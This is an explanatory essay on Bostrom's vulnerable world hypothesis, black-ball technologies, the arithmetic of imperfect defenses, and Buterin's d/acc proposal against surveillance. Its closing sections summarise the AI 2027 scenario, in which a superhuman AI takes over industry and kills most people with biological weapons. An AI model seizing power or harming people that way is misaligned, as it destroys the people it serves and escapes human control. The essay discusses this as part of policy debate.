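# Black-ball technologies and whether defense can neutralize them

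## What is a black-ball technology, and what would neutralize one?

A black-ball technology is an invention that by default destroys or devastates the civilization that makes it. The term comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn of possible ideas, discoveries and inventions. Most of the balls drawn so far were white, meaning beneficial. Others were gray, meaning they did moderate harm or mixed good with bad. A black ball would ruin the civilization that drew it, and no ball can be put back, because people can't uninvent a technology.

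Humanity has not yet invented a black-ball technology. Bostrom attributes this to luck, not to careful technology policy. His main example is a hypothetical world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a few common materials. The nearest historical cases involve inventions that came from elsewhere, such as the European ships and weapons that were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

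The simple urn is a flawed picture of research because each ball's color comes as a complete surprise and no draw affects any other. Real inventions give clues beforehand. For example, a physicist working on a cheaper way to enrich uranium has a fair idea of who might want it. Inventions also lead to others, and some cannot come before others. To account for this, Bostrom gives the balls textures that hint at their color, ties some of them together with elastic, and makes the urn a long tube. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of jostling prospectors.

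The color categories also need revising, because how black a ball is depends on what else a civilization has when the ball arrives. Defensive technology could therefore make a ball less black. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that disputes Bostrom's conclusions, starts from the observation that one invention can be the antidote to another, so a ball that would have been black is gray if the antidote came first. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), gives the example of fire, which is much easier to deal with in a society that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and fire laws. Whether a virus can start a pandemic likewise depends on people's immune systems.

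### The hypothesis

Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version carries a condition. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That phrase is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

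1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
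3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would help to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event that kills 15 percent of humanity or does comparable harm, or one that cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less, and most of the lost output recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to far stronger policing and world governance, and he thinks a catastrophe on this scale would be enough.

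He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen notes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology anyone might ever invent. A cheap doomsday device would refute the rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but its existence would not show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* proposes an upper bound of about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But the good record so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because the urn may be a long tube, in which case past draws all come from the near end and are a poor sample of what lies deeper in.

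Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they had learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a blaze that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has run only basic checks on the chemistry, so the planet is just an illustration of how one discovery could end a long safe history.

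### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the devastation would come about. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that actors in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to cause devastation. One example is a recipe for a deadly pandemic virus that anyone with basic training in biology could follow. A more destructive technology can meet this threshold even if it is harder to use. Suppose that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that such a world reaches the threshold. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the world would be vulnerable, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

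Only a person with very unusual values would do such a thing, but in a Type-2 vulnerability, incentives lead ordinary actors to do the damage. In Type-2a, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have a reason to. For example, if either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other's missiles by firing first, neither could safely wait in a crisis. In Type-2b, many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which everyday emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.

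In a Type-0 case, a technology carries a hidden risk that well-meaning users trigger by accident. An example would be a physics experiment that set off a reaction converting the whole Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter, though physicists estimate the chance of this at practically zero. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the users would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they all misjudged the danger. If they knew of the risk but took it for fear that a rival would get there first, the case is Type-2a.

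A single field of research can produce more than one type of black-ball technology. Advances in biology might let a lone fanatic create a plague, which is Type-1, and might also let governments build a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, which is a different type.

### Closing a vulnerability and stabilizing it

In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when the dangerous discovery is made. It closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when civilization regresses so far that nobody can use the discovery. Stabilization leaves the vulnerability open. The bomb or virus still works as well as ever, but changes in policing or governance keep anyone from setting it off.

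Vaccines and clean indoor air would close the vulnerability created by an engineered virus if they held any outbreak to a handful of cases, because releasing the virus would then do little harm. Background checks and constant monitoring of everyone able to make the virus would stabilize the vulnerability, but the monitoring would have to work every day and in every country for as long as the recipe exists. Vaccines and filters also need upkeep, since viruses change and filters wear out, but they do not depend on finding the attacker in time.

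Deterrence is hard to classify in this scheme. A Type-2a vulnerability combines a destructive ability with an incentive to use it, and a submarine that can retaliate after any attack weakens the incentive to strike first. But the submarine doesn't stop incoming warheads, so it isn't protective in the way a vaccine is.

Bostrom considers four routes to stabilization and puts little faith in two of them. Stopping technological development would mean ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, which he regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives would do little against a Type-1 vulnerability. He puts the benefit of halving the number of people willing to cause devastation at only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them a new technology would require, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. If a thousand such people exist and devastation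 takes between one and a thousand of them, cutting their number to 500 prevents devastation only if it takes more than 500. The chance of that is about 10 percent (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1,000). With a million such people and a requirement of up to a million, the chance is 5 percent.

Preventive policing and global governance remain.

| Type | Source of the danger | Remedy Bostrom assigns |
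|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few people with the means and the will | Preventive policing, with global governance to make every state carry it out |
| Type-2a | States with a reason to strike or to take huge risks | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Many people, each doing a little damage | Global governance; intensive policing only where the damaging acts are hard to observe |
| Type-0 | An honest mistake | No direct answer from either |

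Policing is central only in the first row. A government that sees everything inside its borders can still have a reason to launch its missiles, and Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. The last row has a gap because policing and governance stop people from doing what nearly everyone else wants to prevent, whereas in a Type-0 case, by definition, everyone who matters has agreed to proceed. More caution could help there, provided that a less careful group doesn't go ahead instead.

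Bostrom concludes that the two remedies together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, but not that the world should adopt them. He grants that a surveillance system or a world government could turn despotic, and he offers his argument as one reason for the remedies, which other reasons may outweigh.

### Defense and the order of inventions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed another response in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means building technologies that favor defense without giving central authorities more power. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he rejected Bostrom's idea of universal surveillance, arguing that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves.

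The proposal relies on the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, cite a common way to measure it. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. They stress that any such figure holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so a technology can favor defense on a land border and be irrelevant to a computer network. They also treat the advantage of moving first separately. Type-2a depends on that advantage, and a country that is expensive to invade could still have good reason to fear a surprise attack.

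Defense can also have the advantage without closing the vulnerability. If a defense stops 99 attacks in 100 and a hundred people try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. That risk may be bearable with bombs, but not with a pathogen that needs only one release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, adds that defenses would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, since attackers can switch to whichever weapon remains unblocked. Some defensive work also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software flaws, which defenders use to fix the flaws and attackers use to exploit them.

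Bostrom proposed a version of the defensive idea in 2002, well before Buterin. His principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can work even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention still matters. For instance, he would have researchers avoid laser enrichment of uranium and put effort into monitoring disease outbreaks.

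The order in which the balls come out matters a lot. Suppose every black ball has one antidote and the order is random. A given antidote then comes out before its black ball half the time, and the chance that all ten of ten antidotes do is one in 1,024. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* proposes wide and fast progress with no attempt to steer it from above. Wide progress helps because a black ball does no harm if its antidote comes out in the same handful, but the gain is modest. When people draw 100 balls ten at a time, a given antidote arrives in time in about 55 percent of cases instead of 50.

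Speed helps more, at least when a black ball takes time to do its damage. If a technology brings a 1 percent chance of disaster every month until its antidote appears, a ten-year gap means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Inventing everything twice as fast halves the gap and lowers the chance to 45 percent. Bringing only the antidote forward by five years also lowers it to 45 percent, without hastening the danger, and bringing it forward by ten years removes the gap. Speeding up protective technologies is therefore better than speeding up everything, whenever people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones.

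People often cannot foresee which technologies will be dangerous or control when they arrive. The essay points out that nobody in the early days of quantum mechanics could have foreseen nuclear war, and that a ban on laser enrichment would bind companies such as GE and Hitachi but North Korea would ignore it. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, accept that the approach requires both foresight and some control over timing, and judge that each is sometimes available. They cite as a precedent low-emission energy, which governments have deliberately advanced to limit climate change. They would also speed up safety features and harmless substitutes for risky technologies, as well as defenses. Nielsen observes that Bostrom and Buterin both leave unsolved how to make protective work pay, since safety is largely a public good and markets undersupply it.

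All of this presupposes that an antidote exists. The case for unsteered progress explicitly rests on the assumption that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, and that only the path there is dangerous. Bostrom does not accept this assumption, because destruction may keep its advantage over defense even at that point, and then no order of inventions would remove the vulnerability. He thinks nuclear weapons may be an example.

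## Could anything defend against nuclear bombs that anyone could build?

Making a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials.

Bostrom's story begins with real events. On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. In Bostrom's version, Szilard also realizes that a battery, a metal object and some glass, arranged in a particular way, would set off a nuclear explosion.

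Szilard tries to keep this secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. If he asks them not to publish without saying why, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the secret himself. If 300 physicists worked it out and each had a 1 percent chance of publishing, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one did. Some might publish on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen bomb secrets despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the article's author thought secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism.

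Szilard then recruits Albert Einstein, and together they warn President Roosevelt. In real history, their warning led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. In the story, the government bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It has to close university physics departments without giving a reason, and the banned physicists try to guess it. Some guess correctly and tell their colleagues. Employees let details slip, spies carry them abroad, and foreign scientists make the discovery on their own.

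The last resort is to confiscate the materials. No modern society can do without metal. A government could ban glass and seize windowpanes, but broken glass would lie around for a long time, and people would hide batteries. Bostrom expects the political will for such measures only after a few cities have been destroyed. In his optimistic version, many more cities are destroyed, and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and the threat of execution on the spot. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and electric current.

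All three measures aim to keep people from making the bomb. Bostrom doubts that any technology could protect against nuclear weapons, but otherwise says much less about whether a society could live with the bomb.

### What each defense would have to achieve

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and if each killed a million people, nobody would be left. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, or 1,200 attacks of that size. A defense would therefore have to stop at least 85 percent of the attacks, or cut the deaths from each attack by as much.

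Blast shelters could in principle reduce deaths, but only among people who are inside when the bomb explodes. Switzerland built shelters for its population on the assumption that an attack would come with some warning. A bomb built in a rented room would explode without warning, so people would have to work, sleep and go to school underground to be protected. They would also have to search everyone at the door, since an attacker could carry a bomb inside. Shelters would do more for people downwind, who have time to take cover before the fallout arrives.

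Emptying the cities looks better in theory. A bomb that kills everyone within 4 kilometers would kill a million people in a city as dense as Paris, which has about 20,000 people per square kilometer. To keep the toll of 8,000 such bombs below 1.2 billion, each would have to kill fewer than 150,000 people. That would require a density below 3,000 people per square kilometer, slightly less than that of Los Angeles. If humanity spread out evenly over all the habitable land, at about 80 people per square kilometer, each bomb would kill about 4,000 people and all 8,000 would kill 32 million.

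So dispersal could keep deaths under the threshold even if nobody stopped any attacks. But Bostrom also counts it as devastation if world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade, and much of the world's output depends on people working close together. The panicked flight he describes would probably cause such a fall, though a planned move over several decades might avoid it.

Detectors would have to find the bomb before it went off. Real detectors can pick up plutonium and uranium because both are radioactive, and both are also scarce. Nielsen retells an account of the American weapons designer Ted Taylor, who believed that a crude bomb needed only plutonium, explosives and things from a hardware store. A physicist who read Taylor's remarks later worked out a design. The real world's main protection is therefore that plutonium is hard to make and governments control it.

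Bostrom's bomb has no scarce ingredient. Every phone contains glass, metal and a battery, so a detector would have to recognize the dangerous arrangement of these materials, which the attacker might not assemble until the last moment. False alarms would also far outnumber real ones. If scanners checked one object for each of the world's 8 billion people, 8,000 of those objects were bombs, and the scanners wrongly flagged one harmless object in a thousand, they would raise about 8 million false alarms.

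Missile defenses would not help, because they intercept weapons in flight, and an attacker would carry this bomb in a bag or already have it in the building. Preventive policing would have to stop the attacker instead.

### How leaky a defense can be

No defense stops every attack, and how much that matters depends on how many successful attacks it would take to devastate civilization. If each successful attack kills a million people, a defense that stops 90 percent of the 8,000 attacks still allows 800 million deaths, which is below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. A defense that stops 99 percent allows 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

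Even if a defense stopped 90 percent of attacks, the economic damage could still count as devastation. The world has only several hundred cities of more than a million people, and the remaining 800 bombs could hit all of them. Attacks would also continue after the first 8,000. About 130 million people are born each year, and at one attacker per million, 130 of them would grow up to be attackers. Even if a defense stopped 99 percent of their attacks, a bomb would still destroy a city about every nine months.

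A defense must be far more reliable if a single successful attack is enough to devastate the world. If it stops 99.9 percent of attacks, each independently, the probability that at least one of 8,000 attempts succeeds is 99.97 percent (1 minus 0.999 to the power 8,000). To lower that probability to 10 percent, the defense could let through no more than about one attack in 76,000. An imperfect defense could therefore reduce the damage from city-destroying bombs to a survivable level, but it could not do the same for a pathogen that kills billions from a single release unless it also limited how far the pathogen spreads.

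This is also why Bostrom treats ease and destructiveness as a trade-off. The easier a weapon is to build, the more people will try, and the more destructive it is, the fewer of them need to succeed. If each bomb killed 100,000 people, about as many as died at Hiroshima, 8,000 bombs would kill 800 million, which is below the threshold even with no defense. With larger bombs, hundreds of people acting independently, each for their own reasons, would be enough to cross it.

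Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 percent of Type-1 risk also applies to defense, because stopping half of all attacks has the same effect as halving the number of attackers. Suppose the number of successful attacks needed for catastrophe is between one and 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Stopping half the attacks then lowers the risk by about 8 percent, stopping 90 percent lowers it by 26 percent, stopping 99 percent by 51 percent, and stopping 99.9 percent by 77 percent. Each further tenfold improvement removes about another quarter of the original risk, until the only risk left is from cases where a handful of successful attacks is enough.

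A defense that stops only some attacks can also delay catastrophe, provided that attacks are rare. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modeled a world in which thousands or millions of people could end civilization. A civilization's expected lifetime in the model is less than one divided by the product of two numbers, one for the deadliness of its biotechnology and one for its psychology and social conditions. Suppose that a million people could end civilization and that each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is then 1 percent, and civilization lasts about a century on average. A defense that stopped 90 percent of attempts would extend this to about a thousand years. Sotos's own estimate of the median survival time is decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology.

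### Is one in a million the right number?

Bostrom gives no data for his figure. He argues that among billions of people some will do almost anything out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity, and that after the first attack more would think of using a bomb. He compares them to hackers who have shut down city services for ransom, but concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear bomb.

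The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, its leader, Shoko Asahara, first promised to avert the apocalypse, then taught that only members would survive it, and finally decided to hasten it. He seems to have made the last change after the cult's humiliation in the 1990 parliamentary election. The cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium for nuclear weapons. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but its repeated attempted biological attacks apparently harmed nobody.

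Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Most of the officials and experts interviewed by the staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations for *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out its crimes. Ordinary members worked in the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for. So even in an apocalyptic cult, only about one member in several thousand is known to have carried out attacks.

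A dozen attackers in Japan's population of about 125 million is roughly one in 10 million, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. This estimate is crude and could be wrong in either direction. Japan is unusual in having produced Aum, so the rate may be too high for the world as a whole. But the count includes only people who joined one group and persisted with weapons that were very hard to make, so the rate may also be too low. The table shows how much the rate matters.

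| Willing attackers | Attempts among 8 billion people | Deaths if each success kills a million and defense stops 90% | Chance of at least one success if defense stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | 8,000 | 800 million | 99.97% |
| 1 per 10 million | 800 | 80 million | 55% |
| 1 per 100 million | 80 | 8 million | 8% |

If one person in 10 million attacked with a city-destroying bomb and there were no defense, 800 million people would die, which is just below Bostrom's threshold for deaths. But if a single successful attack were enough to cross that threshold, then even at this rate, a defense that stopped 99.9 percent of attacks would be more likely than not to fail.

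Aum's record also shows how much of the world's safety has come from these weapons being hard to build. Bleek finds that the cult kept trying after each setback and that members' earlier crimes made later ones easier to commit. In Bostrom's world, the same dozen people would not have needed the uranium prospecting, the plants, the staff or most of the money, which gave the police something to notice.

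Al-Qaeda is evidence about a different motive. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's effort to find out whether the group had weapons of mass destruction, describes its decade-long attempt to steal or build a nuclear bomb. He writes that its leaders chose weapons for their effect, not because they were easy to get. They showed little interest in crude poisons, and Osama bin Laden's deputy called off a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway for "something better". Mowatt-Larssen thinks one likely reason no nuclear attack came is that a working bomb was hard to get, along with counterterrorism pressure after 2001. If nuclear bombs had been easy to build, the most effective weapon would also have been among the easiest to get.

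But al-Qaeda wanted to drive back American power and overthrow governments in the Islamic world, not to end civilization. A group like this might destroy a city, but it would have reason to avoid a weapon that also killed its own supporters. The number of willing attackers therefore probably shrinks as weapons become more destructive. The arithmetic above uses 8,000 for both the city bomb and the doomsday weapon, which is probably too high for the doomsday weapon. Even a far smaller number would leave the world in danger, though, because one attacker could be enough.

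The historical record may also leave out people who have had no reason to act so far. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) points out that some people would become dangerous only once world-destroying technology was widely available. Its example is negative utilitarians, who hold that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this view seems to call for destroying humanity, since nobody would then be left to suffer. Holding the view is very different from acting on it, and no one knows how many of its followers would act.

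The long record of officers never firing nuclear weapons without orders is weak evidence about the size of the apocalyptic residual. Military services screen these officers, and there are too few of them to test a rate as low as one in a million. Even if 10,000 officers had been able to launch a weapon on their own, that rate would give only a 1 percent chance that any of them belonged to the residual.

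### Do such recipes exist?

A natural objection is that if a few common materials could make a nuclear bomb, someone would have set one off by accident long ago. People make the same argument about ice-nine, the fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. If ice-nine formed easily, it would have formed by now, and nobody would be alive.

Nielsen accepts this argument for things that would soon happen by chance. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understands water can go straight to the promising arrangements instead of searching at random, and new weapons usually come from this kind of search. The accident argument is therefore good evidence against a bomb that goes off whenever a battery touches metal and glass, but weak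 evidence against one that needs a precise arrangement. Likewise, only people who had learned chemistry could set fire to the planet with magnesium sand.

The cost of energy is not a barrier to building a nuclear bomb either. Nielsen calculates that electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000, while a large American thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton. A first bomb is expensive because its builders must find out how to release the energy and obtain the material. Expert intuition is also a poor guide to what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer in the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well.

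None of this shows that an easy recipe for mass destruction exists. In the 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts even that individuals are becoming more dangerous, having seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes or hacking. The post quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who found that the deadliness of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally deadly per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams. This is a good reason to doubt a gradual slide toward Bostrom's scenario, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden one, because data on the power of individual attackers would also have looked flat in Szilard's world until his walk.

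Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the feared discoveries "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today but expects people to find some if science continues under its present institutions. He doesn't argue for this in detail because, he says, that would require conveying an entire culture. He suspects that people's views depend on their training, since physicists and chemists have seen how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter and economists mostly have not.

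Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis holds instead that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen sees the two hypotheses as ends of a range, but both can be true, because Bostrom's threshold is far short of extinction. A technology that was sure to kill 2 billion people and leave the rest alive would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense but still friendly in Nielsen's.

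Other inventions could make some recipes for ruin harmless. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have invented. Bostrom's easy bomb is probably not fully dominant, because a population that had already spread out thinly enough could survive it, though spreading out would make people much poorer. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be dominant. Nielsen considers such a method implausible, but thinks the only protection against it would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it.

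## What do d/acc advocates propose instead of surveillance?

Preventive policing aims to find dangerous people before they act, whereas Buterin would put more effort into making their attacks fail. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he responds to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. He describes the choice as one between "armor the sheep" and "hunt down all the wolves", and complains that discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only the second can work.

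His reasons concern power as much as safety. He published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, days after the board of the AI company OpenAI tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. He complained that the board had relied on secret information and refused to explain its decision until employees threatened to quit. He thought the problem went well beyond OpenAI, writing that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and depend on the group using it wisely.

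### Why easy defense might help free societies

Buterin argues that people fight until the strongest rules everyone else when attack is easy, but that a small community can refuse to submit when defense is easy. His main example is Switzerland, where the provinces hold much of the power and voters settle major questions by referendum. He credits skillful politics and the mountains, which helped protect the country when Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it. Another example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose societies, according to the scholar James C. Scott, stayed beyond the reach of lowland states. Buterin's example of terrain that favors attack is the open Eurasian steppe.

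A few chosen cases can't establish a rule, and medieval castles are an exception. A castle was hard to attack, but the lord inside it ruled the peasants outside. Buterin accepts this in his 2025 sequel, *d/acc*, where he says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not a feudal lord's. Defense therefore helps freedom only if ordinary people control it. A vaccine that only one government could make might stop a plague, but it would also give that government power over everyone who needed the vaccine. Mountains don't keep out viruses as they do armies, so the examples also leave open whether anyone can build a barrier against a black ball.

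Another of Buterin's arguments comes from his work with Gitcoin Grants, which divides a pool of money among Ethereum projects according to how many people donate to each. After a dispute over some of the recipients, he proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, which is partly why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. Good defenses reduce the number of decisions about whom to punish. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers, and quick access to vaccines gives officials less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

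### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defense into four fields, two for physical threats and two for threats from information. He separates the physical threats by size and the information threats by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is.

| Field | Typical threats | Defenses he favors |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical threats | Invasion, nuclear war | Local power and food supplies, satellite internet |
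| Small physical threats | Natural and engineered diseases | Clean indoor air, early detection, locally made vaccines |
| Plainly hostile information | Hacking | Secure chips and operating systems, cryptography |
| Disputed information | Scams, misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings built into apps |

He prefers resilience to weapons as a defense against large threats, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he warned that people who start building weapons because of one war cannot know how the weapons will be used a few years later. He is more hopeful about defending against disease, and in the sequel he imagines an outbreak in 2042 that clean air, masks and home tests end within two months.

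His favorite tools against hacking include zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. For example, a voter could prove that they are a citizen and have not already voted, without revealing who they are. This matters for surveillance because an institution could check the one thing it needs to know without collecting everything else.

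For disputed information, he admires Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts. A simple vote would favor whichever political side had more voters. X instead fits a model to all the votes, which in simplified form is:

vote = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

Polarity stands for political leaning. Suppose users on one side have a polarity of 1, users on the other side have −1, and everyone's friendliness is zero. If one side votes +1 on a note and the other votes −1, the model gives the note a polarity of 1 and a helpfulness of zero. If both sides vote +1, the note gets a helpfulness of 1, and X shows it. The system has weaknesses. Early in the Gaza war, some notes appeared a day late, after people had formed their opinions, and critics worried that organized Russian accounts were getting notes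 about Ukraine taken down.

Some of these fields could do much more about a black ball than others. Clean air and vaccines might close a Type-1 vulnerability. Community Notes could not stop a bomb or a virus, although it might help people agree on a response. Buterin admits that calling some of these tools defense is a stretch.

### The alternatives he rejects

The sequel considers what would happen if people gave up one of d/acc's three main elements: defense, decentralization and acceleration.

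Without d/acc's focus on defense, everyone would get powerful technology, regardless of what it could do. This might prevent a dictatorship, but wherever attack had the advantage, there would be a constant risk of catastrophe, and a risk that someone would offer protection and then keep power permanently. Bostrom's hypothetical easy nuclear bomb is an extreme case, because spreading the recipe would only add attackers.

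The alternative to accelerating technology is trying to slow it down. Buterin objects that delay does great harm, because technology has brought huge gains in health and wealth. He also thinks a slowdown could not last without totalitarian control, because whoever cheated would get ahead. He grants that restraint sometimes works for a while, and cites the limited spread of nuclear weapons so far.

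Without decentralization, a central authority would run the defenses. Here Buterin quotes Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear and that would continuously upload video and audio for computers to interpret. His objection is that the center is often the source of the danger, and he gives three examples from Covid:

- **The origin of the virus.** He says that research funded by several major governments, which altered viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, may have caused the pandemic. This is contested. Nobody has settled whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, and in 2023 Buterin wrote only that it "may or may not have leaked".
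- **Airborne spread.** He says that the World Health Organization (WHO) failed for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. This is his best-supported example. The WHO told the public in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne, and did not plainly say otherwise until late 2021.
- **Compulsion.** He says that forced social distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that may last for decades. There was certainly a backlash, but people disagree about how much of it the mandates caused and whether the lives they saved were worth it.

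The WHO's mistake supports his argument well, because one authority's error affected advice in many countries at once. A laboratory leak would support it less clearly. It would show that governments can create dangers their own police would not stop, but it would also be a reason for stricter international oversight of laboratories, which is a form of global governance.

Buterin's larger fear is that a bad central authority might never lose power. Even the harshest empires of the past could not watch everyone, so opponents could find a distant place to regroup. AI could remove that limit. His example is Russia, where the authorities let a protest go ahead and later use facial recognition to find the participants. An army of robots would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse an order. He suggests that people who trust their own government imagine a randomly chosen major government having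 this power instead.

He also asked people in nine online polls whether they would prefer one group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose to wait every time, even when the monopolist was an international body. The respondents were self-selected, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Their preference for delay is also in some tension with his own argument against slowing technology.

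Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objects in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He agrees that armor is better where it is possible, but would decide case by case. Buterin had already conceded in 2023 that nobody wants to live in literal body armor, so the two mainly disagree about how many threats are like murder. But police usually catch murderers after the crime, and society survives in the meantime. With a weapon that kills billions, they would have to catch nearly every would-be attacker beforehand, which is much harder.

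### Would the defenses arrive in time?

Buterin considers short AI timelines the strongest objection to his 2023 essay. Vaccines, air filters and secure computers could take decades to spread, but superhuman AI might arrive within a few years and make attacks much easier. He told Wiblin that his estimates ranged from five years to 500, so he wanted some work on every timescale. He also said that people who want to delay AI need to say what they would do with the extra time.

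In *AI 2027*, the leading AI covers prairies with factories and then kills most people with biological weapons. In his 2025 reply, Buterin objects that the AI's powers grow enormously in this scenario while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can build all those factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings. These defenses would not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

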